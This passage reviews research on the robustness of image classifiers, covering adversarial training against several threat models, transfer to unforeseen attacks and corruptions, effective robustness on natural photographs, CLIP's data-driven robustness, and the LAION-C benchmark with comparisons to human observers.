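Changing 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 each gives a maximum change of 0.01 per value, a Euclidean length of 1 and a sum of 100. Changing one value by 1 gives 1 on all three measures. A per-value limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) therefore allows the first change but not the second, while a limit of 2 on the sum allows only the second.

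Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes the procedure. The attack calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value and changes the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change now exceeds the limit, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed one. After several such steps, often ten, the network trains on the result.

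### Why an average over attacks is not enough

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. An advertiser needs only one alteration that works, even if the blocker handles most others.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish the average error over several types of attack from the error against an attacker who picks the most effective type for each picture. A good average shows that some transfer has occurred, but security depends on the second error. If each of three attacks fools a network on a different 20% of pictures, the network's average accuracy under attack is 80%, but an attacker who can use all three fools it on 60% of pictures.

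### Scores on unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, each with one of eight attacks at some strength. They used the other six attacks to test transfer from the two standard kinds of training, which limit either the change to each value or the total size of the change. One of the six limits the sum of the changes, one warps the picture, and one alters the wave patterns that JPEG files store. The last three add fog, snow or a stripy texture called Gabor noise, with details adjusted to mislead the network.

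The score is a network's accuracy under an attack, summed over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by networks trained on that attack. A score of 50 means the network was half as accurate as the best of those networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, per-value attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
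| Per value, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per value, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Total size, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Per value and total size | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against perturbations limited in total size improved the scores on every unforeseen attack except fog, including warping and snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes. But the network was only about half as good as networks trained against each specific attack, and adding a second attack to the training doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2. Stronger training against perturbations limited per value raised the score on that attack but lowered the average on the others, so a developer who tested only on the training attack would have picked a network that was less robust to the others.

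Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 under the same title, using 19 attacks and all 1,000 categories. The main score is now plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks: JPEG, warping, snow, Gabor noise, uneven pixelation, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons and a "glitch" that shifts the colours in horizontal bars.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Per-value attack, 4/255 | Average, eight unforeseen attacks |
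|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained per value | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on total size | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained per value | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

These accuracies are much lower than the earlier scores, partly because the earlier version divided accuracy by the specialists' results and its attacks had to make a model give one particular wrong answer. People classified 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so the attacks mostly left the pictures recognizable.

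Kaufmann and colleagues recommend total-size training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and per-value training scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, total-size training averaged 10.2% and per-value training averaged 10.4%. Both scored below 1% on the coloured polygons.

DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled pictures without any adversarial training, has the best score in the table, 27.7% under the eight unforeseen attacks. It also scored 15.3% under the per-value attack, but AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced that to 0.0%, while the per-value ResNet-50 still scored 33.8%. Stronger versions of the unforeseen attacks might similarly lower DINOv2's 27.7%.

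### A problem in which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They use an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature equals the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time and each of 10,000 weak features is very weakly correlated with it.

One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to make all the weak features lean away from the label. Another may change the features by up to 2 in total. That is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which averages 300 in the direction of the label.

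| The classifier relies on | Accuracy under small changes everywhere | Accuracy under one large change |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| The average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. Reversing the weak features of examples with label 1 makes those features lean towards −1, while the strong feature stays 1 in 95% of the examples. Flipping the strong feature of examples with label −1 makes it 1 in 95% of them, while their weak features still lean towards −1. The two groups then have the same distribution of features but opposite labels. A classifier that answers "1" on 70% of one group also does so on 70% of the other, so it is right on 70% of the examples with label 1 and 30% of those with label −1. The two accuracies add up to 100% whatever the share of "1" answers. The same holds with the labels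 swapped, so the classifier does no better on average than one that always answers "1".

Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker version of this result for small pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts. They warn that these artificial problems are much simpler than real data. The proof shows that two kinds of robustness can conflict, but experiments are needed to test whether they do in photographs.

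### Training on several attacks at once

Their experiments found a much milder conflict. For each training image, they computed the strongest perturbation of each type and trained on whichever caused the higher loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may use either attack in a pair. The last row gives the highest accuracy possible if learning to resist one attack did not reduce accuracy against the other.

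| Training | Per value or sum | Per value or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Per value only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Robustness from training on a single attack transferred poorly to other attacks, especially between pixel changes and rotations. Training on both worked fairly well, scoring about 5 points below the ideal. Unlike the artificial problem, photographs evidently contain features that survive both attacks.

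Training on two attacks doesn't fully protect a model against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a rotation and shift with a pixel change, weakening each to stay within a fixed total budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST's handwritten digits. Mixing changes limited per pixel value with changes limited by their sum lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

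Training on three size limits at once gave only about 50% accuracy on MNIST. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a network becomes hard to attack by following the gradient of the loss but does not become robust. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so brightening them slightly did not change the loss, and the training attack had no gradient to follow. Attacks that work by trial and error succeeded by making a few pixels much brighter. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have missed this weakness.

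*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposed a different scheme, which picks the most damaging of the three size limits at every step of the attack. This didn't help against other kinds of attack when *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10. A network trained this way averaged 46.9% accuracy on perturbations outside its training, compared with 47.7% for plain total-size training.

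### Training against a perceptual distance

Instead of adding attacks to a list, developers can try to define one threat model broad enough to contain them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim for the set of all changes that people can't notice. Since they can't consult a person at every training step, they approximate what people notice with a neural network:

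$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's activations for picture $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates just because of its size. The threat model contains every picture within a fixed distance of the original.

To check this measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the perceptual distance had a correlation of 0.94 (where 1 is perfect) with how often people noticed a difference. Pixel-based distances differ widely between equally noticeable attacks, so a pixel limit large enough to include them all would also allow enormous changes. The perceptual distance avoids much of this problem.

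They tested their method on ImageNet-100 with five attacks, none of which it had used in training:

| Attack | Trained per value | Trained on total size | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Per value | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| Total size | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Pixel-shifting | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
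| Worst of the five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The large improvement from 12.3% to 32.5% comes from pixel-shifting and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, one version of the method reached 27.8% against the worst of four attacks, while direct training on all four reached 21.4%. That version had lower clean accuracy (71.6% versus 84.0%) but took a quarter of the training time.

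The perceptual set used in training already included most of the test attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the pixel-based and pixel-shifting threat models as nearly contained in the perceptual one, and nearly every picture vulnerable to a total-size or pixel-shifting attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The perceptual set is a useful way to specify many perturbations at once, but these results are weak evidence of transfer to perturbations outside that set. The training also didn't make the network robust to the whole set, since the strongest perceptual attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

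Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks are a more independent test. On the original five attacks, perceptual training averaged 46.4% on ImageNet-100 and total-size training 39.5%. On the eight, they scored 26.2% and 25.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared. Adding the penalty on feature variation from Dai and colleagues' bound raised the score on the eight attacks to 29.5%.

### Letting the size vary by example

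Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that Laidlaw and colleagues' gains came less from the perceptual distance than from how their attack handled the size limit. During training, that attack subtracts a penalty for large changes instead of strictly forbidding them. They kept the penalty but replaced the perceptual distance with plain total size:

$$\max_\delta\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

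The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a larger change is penalized, and it follows the same schedule for every picture. When the network is confidently right, a large change can raise the loss enough to outweigh the penalty, so training can use a larger perturbation. If the network is already confidently wrong, extra change raises the loss little, and the picture stays nearly as it was.

Most of the methods were adjusted to similar clean accuracy, and the results were averaged over perturbations not used in training. These perturbations included Gaussian noise and blur as well as attacks.

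| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total size, fixed limit | 47.7% | 33.4% |
| Perceptual | 49.4% | 37.4% |
| Total size, penalty | 55.4% | 40.5% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly 90% of the gain over training with a fixed limit came from greater robustness to recolouring, pixel-shifting and another warping attack. The training used none of these attacks, and its penalty measures pixel changes rather than perceived ones, so this result is better evidence of transfer than the perceptual results. However, a penalty sets no firm boundary, so we can't say exactly which perturbations the training included.

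Varying the perturbation size by example doesn't explain the whole gain. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained a network with a fixed limit that they lowered for pictures it had trouble classifying, its average rose by only 0.8 points. Two earlier methods that adapt the total size to each example, MMA and DDN, scored 45.2% and 36.1%, below plain total-size training, possibly because they look for the smallest change that fools the network, while other attacks often use larger ones. The penalty method also remains insecure, because the strongest perceptual attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%.

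### Does the robustness extend to corruptions?

In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training cost a ResNet-50 about ten points of accuracy on ImageNet-C. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published networks, whose developers had not chosen the perturbation size with corruptions in mind. When they varied the per-value limit on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corruptions rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7% at 1/255, but was only 73.8% at the usual 8/255. They then tuned each method separately on both datasets:

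| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, per value | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, total size | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 80.5% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6% | 59.3% |

The tuning used the same 15 corruptions as the test, but tuning on the separate development corruptions led to the same results. The gain on CIFAR-10 is substantial. It is also surprising, because the best limit on total perturbation size was only 0.1, about a tenth of the amount by which the corruptions change a picture. On ImageNet-100, however, the gain is less than one point.

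Differences in perturbation size and dataset thus explain most of the disagreement. Adversarial training with perturbations of the usual size makes ImageNet models less robust to corruptions. With carefully chosen small perturbations, it helps a lot on CIFAR-10's small images but very little on larger ones. Kireev and colleagues didn't tune it on the full ImageNet because of the computation required, so a larger gain there remains possible. Even on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions, as noise training had.

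The two rows for Gaussian noise also help explain an earlier disagreement about noise training. In a picture with thousands of values, random noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same total size, so a network trained only on noisy pictures can become specialised to that size. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network had a higher loss on weaker noise than on noise of nearly the training strength. Leaving half of each batch clean mostly prevented this. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, because its worst-case loss also covers smaller changes.

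Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks on ResNet-50 networks twice, once with random settings, like ordinary corruptions, and once with settings optimised to fool the network. Their results show why the same network can look robust in one test and fragile in another. Lower is better for mean corruption error, and higher is better for the other measures.

| Training | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimised settings |
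|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, total size | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, per value | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Adversarial training helped against unforeseen snow or pixelation attacks only when the attacks were optimised. When their settings were random, the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy outweighed any benefit. It was no more sensitive to these random attacks than the ordinary network, since the total-size adversarially trained network kept 77% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary one kept 73%.

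Developers can combine adversarial training with data augmentation. Kireev and colleagues approximated perceptual training, using less compute, by applying small worst-case changes to the activations in several layers. Adding this to AugMix raised accuracy on corruptions from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100. Kaufmann and colleagues combined per-value training with PixMix, the augmentation that blends in other images, and raised accuracy on unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1%.

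### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved average robustness across attacks, but a gap remains between the average and the worst case. The 2025 penalty from Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, for instance, raised average robustness over twelve attacks, but for most pictures, at least one of the twelve still succeeded.

*Generalist++* (2025) tests networks on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with none of the corruptions in training, and reports consistently better results than other adversarial training methods. Those methods can do worse than ordinary training on corruptions, so outperforming them is fairly weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit for sound recordings.

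Detecting attacks may transfer to new attacks better than resisting them does. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector on pictures from two closely related gradient-based attacks and tests it on four others. The detector told attacked pictures from clean ones with 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy and caught at least 98% of the attacked ones. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5% to 11% of clean pictures, which would mean many false alarms in a system that is rarely attacked. The attacks were also aimed only at the classifier, while an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

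## Comparisons of many trained models: real photographs and web-scale training

Most of the experiments so far train a few networks and test them on altered copies of the same photographs. Researchers can also collect many more networks that have already been trained and test them on unaltered photographs. This shows whether robustness to programmed corruptions helps on real pictures.

Comparisons of many trained models can show whether two kinds of robustness tend to occur together, but they are weak evidence about why. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some measure meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Any two of these models may differ in design, size, data and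 length of training as well as in augmentation, so a controlled experiment is needed to find the cause of any correlation.

### Effective robustness

Clean accuracy is the most obvious confounder, because a model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on other images too. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new test, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

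To separate the two effects, they plot every model with ordinary training by its accuracy on the standard test and on the new one. They convert both accuracies to log-odds and fit a straight line, which gives the accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect on the new test from an ordinary model that scores $x$ on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above this line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

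Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one. For example, ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet are expected to score about 63% on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet but 69% on ImageNetV2 instead has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

A method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it more on the original one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test when developers add the method to a model. A useful method improves both $\rho$ and relative robustness.

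### Little carry-over to new photographs

On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' scores almost perfectly. The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Almost none of the methods meant to improve robustness raised a model's score above what its clean accuracy predicted.

The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but their gains were small and inconsistent. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 categories, 1.5 for one trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google.

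Taori and colleagues then asked whether effective robustness to corruptions predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the models that were not trained in the ordinary way, the correlation was only 0.24. The corresponding correlation for adversarial perturbations was −0.05. Effective robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur did not have much effective robustness on new photographs, so the correlation could mislead a developer into thinking that training on these corruptions would provide it.

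The results on video were different. In this test, a model classifies the frames around a chosen frame, and only its worst answer counts. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, probably because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, somewhat like those used in training. However, their relative robustness was negative. Among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frame by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second, because the adversarially trained networks were less accurate to begin with.

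ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain different photographs, not perturbed ones in the strict sense, and nothing about how people collected them would make them grainy or blurred. A network that has learned to ignore grain therefore has little to gain on these datasets. The low correlation is strong evidence that corruption scores don't measure robustness in general, but weak evidence about whether noise training helps with real noise.

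### Real blur and artistic renditions

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested real corruption more directly. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names plus the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 pictures in 100 categories. They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 pictures of paintings, toys, sculptures, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The people who collected ImageNet had been told to leave such pictures out.

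The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks. Synthetic blur is the average over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| Stylised pictures | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
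| Adversarial | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Ten times more labelled pictures | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |

Every method that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur, and adversarial training made both worse. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but the gains were smaller on real blur. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur, about a third as much. Training on extra labelled pictures kept about two thirds of its gain. With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points, so the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise could be due to chance, while the 7-point gain is too large for that to be likely.

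None of these methods explicitly trained on blur, but AugMix's overlaid copies of an image resemble it, so real blur is probably similar to the perturbations AugMix trained on.

Augmentation barely helped on two other sets of real photographs. In the first, networks classified North American storefronts by type of business. Without augmentation, their error was 27.2% on new North American photographs and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, and the three other augmentations raised it. In the second, networks labelled clothes that appeared smaller, were more hidden or were seen from a different angle than in training. AugMix raised the average score under these changes from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score under unchanged conditions slightly more.

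### Reconciling the two results

The two teams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R themselves and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, so they accept that augmentation can help on some real pictures. The teams disagree mostly about which test sets should count as "real".

Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over only to real pictures that resemble the synthetic corruptions. This suggestion fits the pattern well, because real blur resembles synthetic blur, while a photograph of a French bakery doesn't resemble any corrupted photograph of an American one. But they did not test it on real photographs. Their distance measure can't be applied to these directly, because it compares each picture before and after an alteration, and a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp original.

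ImageNet-R is hard for the similarity account to explain. Pictures from DeepAugment do not look much like the embroidery or origami in ImageNet-R, yet training on them helped with both ImageNet-R and blur. Hendrycks and colleagues think DeepAugment's distortions make a network rely less on texture, which renditions change and blur destroys. If so, this is another case, like the stylised pictures and ImageNet-C, where the training and test images are related in a way that their appearance doesn't show. The similarity account would then need a measure of resemblance fixed before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it could explain any outcome.

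### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The largest gains on natural photographs came from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while ordinary models lose 12. This improvement is far larger than any in Taori and colleagues' collection.

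CLIP was trained on more pictures than earlier classifiers, and on different ones. It learned from captions instead of category labels, using a loss that matches each picture with its own caption among many others, and it used written descriptions of the categories at test time. Fang and colleagues tested these differences one by one.

Training set size was already an unlikely explanation, because Taori and colleagues had found that training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as a thirty-second of the original, lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. To test captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They compared training on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, to training on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The networks trained on text stayed close to the line for ordinary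 ImageNet models, so captions alone had not made them robust.

They also trained a network on 15 million captioned web pictures. It learned first from the pictures alone, then from labels the researchers obtained by searching the captions for category names, without a language model. Its accuracy was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same data.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training pictures. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use a huge variety of pictures without paying anyone to label them. One weakness of the experiment on ImageNet pictures is that its best network trained with captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, well below CLIP's accuracy. The tests used only natural photographs, drawings and renditions, so they don't show how much of CLIP's robustness to noise or blur comes from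 noisy and blurred pictures in its training data.

### Removing the pictures most like the test

If the variety of web pictures is what matters, the reason may be that they include the test pictures or near copies of them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near copies of test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of the kind used to train CLIP models. About 3.1% of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with a duplicate and 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

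That still leaves open how much of the overall score depends on such pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by how closely a CLIP model's internal descriptions of them agree. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set $D_{\text{IN}}$ and removed every web picture $x$ that was more similar than that:

$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{x'\in D_{\text{IN}}}s(t,x')$$

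Researchers removed close matches to the test pictures from the web data, so that no test picture had a closer match there than in ImageNet. They then retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so the close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models.

Li and colleagues cite the same work for its other finding, that web data overlap with the usual tests, and argue that high scores on those tests may only reflect familiarity with the distortions. Both readings are defensible, because removing close matches to test images leaves most examples of a style in the training data. A drawing of a bridge doesn't closely match a test drawing of a cockatoo, so it can remain, and a network can learn from thousands of such drawings how lines represent objects. Similarly, a network that has seen blurred bridges has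 trained on blur even if it has never seen a blurred cockatoo. To test whether a web-trained model can handle a perturbation it wasn't trained on, researchers need one that hardly appears on the web.

### Six distortions made to be rare

Li and colleagues built LAION-C for this purpose. They sorted 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as "bird" and "boat", and picked 273 validation pictures for each broad category. They then applied six artificial distortions to every picture at five strengths, producing about 131,000 pictures.

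| Distortion | What it does | Mildest | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Slides regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
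| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other pictures | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | By 50 levels out of 255 | By 150 to 255 |

The LAION-C paper offers three pieces of evidence that its distortions are rarer on the web than the corruptions in ImageNet-C. First, ImageNet-C's corruptions were easy to find in LAION. Second, models that did well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C did much worse on LAION-C. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how different two collections of pictures are, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

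The second piece of evidence is the weakest, since a test can be hard simply because the distortion destroys the picture. At full strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. The distance measure is better evidence, but it compares whole collections and doesn't count how many web pictures are glitched or tiled. Some certainly are, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a public program for making such pictures. It is therefore fair to call the six distortions rare, but not absent.

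### 58 models and 19 people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on LAION-C. For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted pictures in a darkened booth, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model score listed | ResNet-50 |
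|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

The best single model, a very large network called EVA, averaged 67.5%, 12 points above the best human scores. GPT-4o got 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's score. In 2018, by contrast, people easily beat networks on distortions the networks hadn't been trained on.

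On mosaics, the best person was still 4.4 points ahead of the best listed model. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" on a distortion is the best of about six people, each tested on it in 300 trials. Each person's score has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, so people and models are too close to rank with confidence on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines. The models' lead on the other three distortions is far too big to be chance.

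They don't seem to succeed in the same way as people. Li and colleagues compared which pictures each got wrong, using a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. An observed agreement of 70% would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.375. The measured values reached only about 0.45; a value of 1 would mean that the person and the model got exactly the same pictures wrong. When stickers cover most of the object, some models probably guess from the visible background.

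The results don't show why the best models were so robust. The leading models are larger than ResNet-50 and trained on more pictures, often at higher resolution. Li and colleagues suggest that some also benefit from being trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures. For those models, covering part of a picture would be close to a specified perturbation. BEiT, another network trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers, which is consistent with that suggestion. But it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes (coloured stars and squares), which also cover the object, so whatever it learned from hidden patches did not extend to them.

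A model's ImageNet-C score is still somewhat informative about its LAION-C score. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both. Unlike Taori and colleagues' measure, Li and colleagues' correlation does not subtract the effect of clean accuracy, so part of the agreement may arise because models that classify clean images better also do better on both tests.

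### What fine-tuning on LAION-C measures

Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large CLIP-based model on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions, to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable in principle.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
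| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None (clean) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

At the most severe level of the vertical-line distortion, where people had outperformed every model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images evidently retain enough information to identify most of the objects, and a model that scores 45% on mosaics is failing to use some of it.

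None of this gain is transfer, because the training set $A$ contained exactly the distortions in the test set $C$. Only the photographs and the random details were new at test time. The result is similar to that of the specialist networks of 2018, which did very well on the distortion they were trained on. Fine-tuning on five of the distortions and testing on the sixth would measure transfer. As with ImageNet-C, the benchmark's makers ask developers not to train on its distortions, except for analysis.

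### Models that answer questions about pictures

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 question-answering models with public parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). They applied 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven more that are either on or off, which gives the benchmark's 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine of the models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture.

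At the lowest strength, between 64% and 91% of the alterations, depending on the model, lowered its score by no more than one point. The more harmful ones were hard to predict by eye. Strong darkening, which makes a picture difficult to make out, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and is barely noticeable, lowered them by 8.1. The worst alterations were enlarging the picture in a way that leaves resampling marks and warping it elastically, which lowered scores by up to 34 points.

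Glass blur did more damage at its lowest severity level than at its highest, so for these models a higher level doesn't always mean more damage, even within a single corruption. A developer who tested only the highest level would have underestimated the damage glass blur can do.

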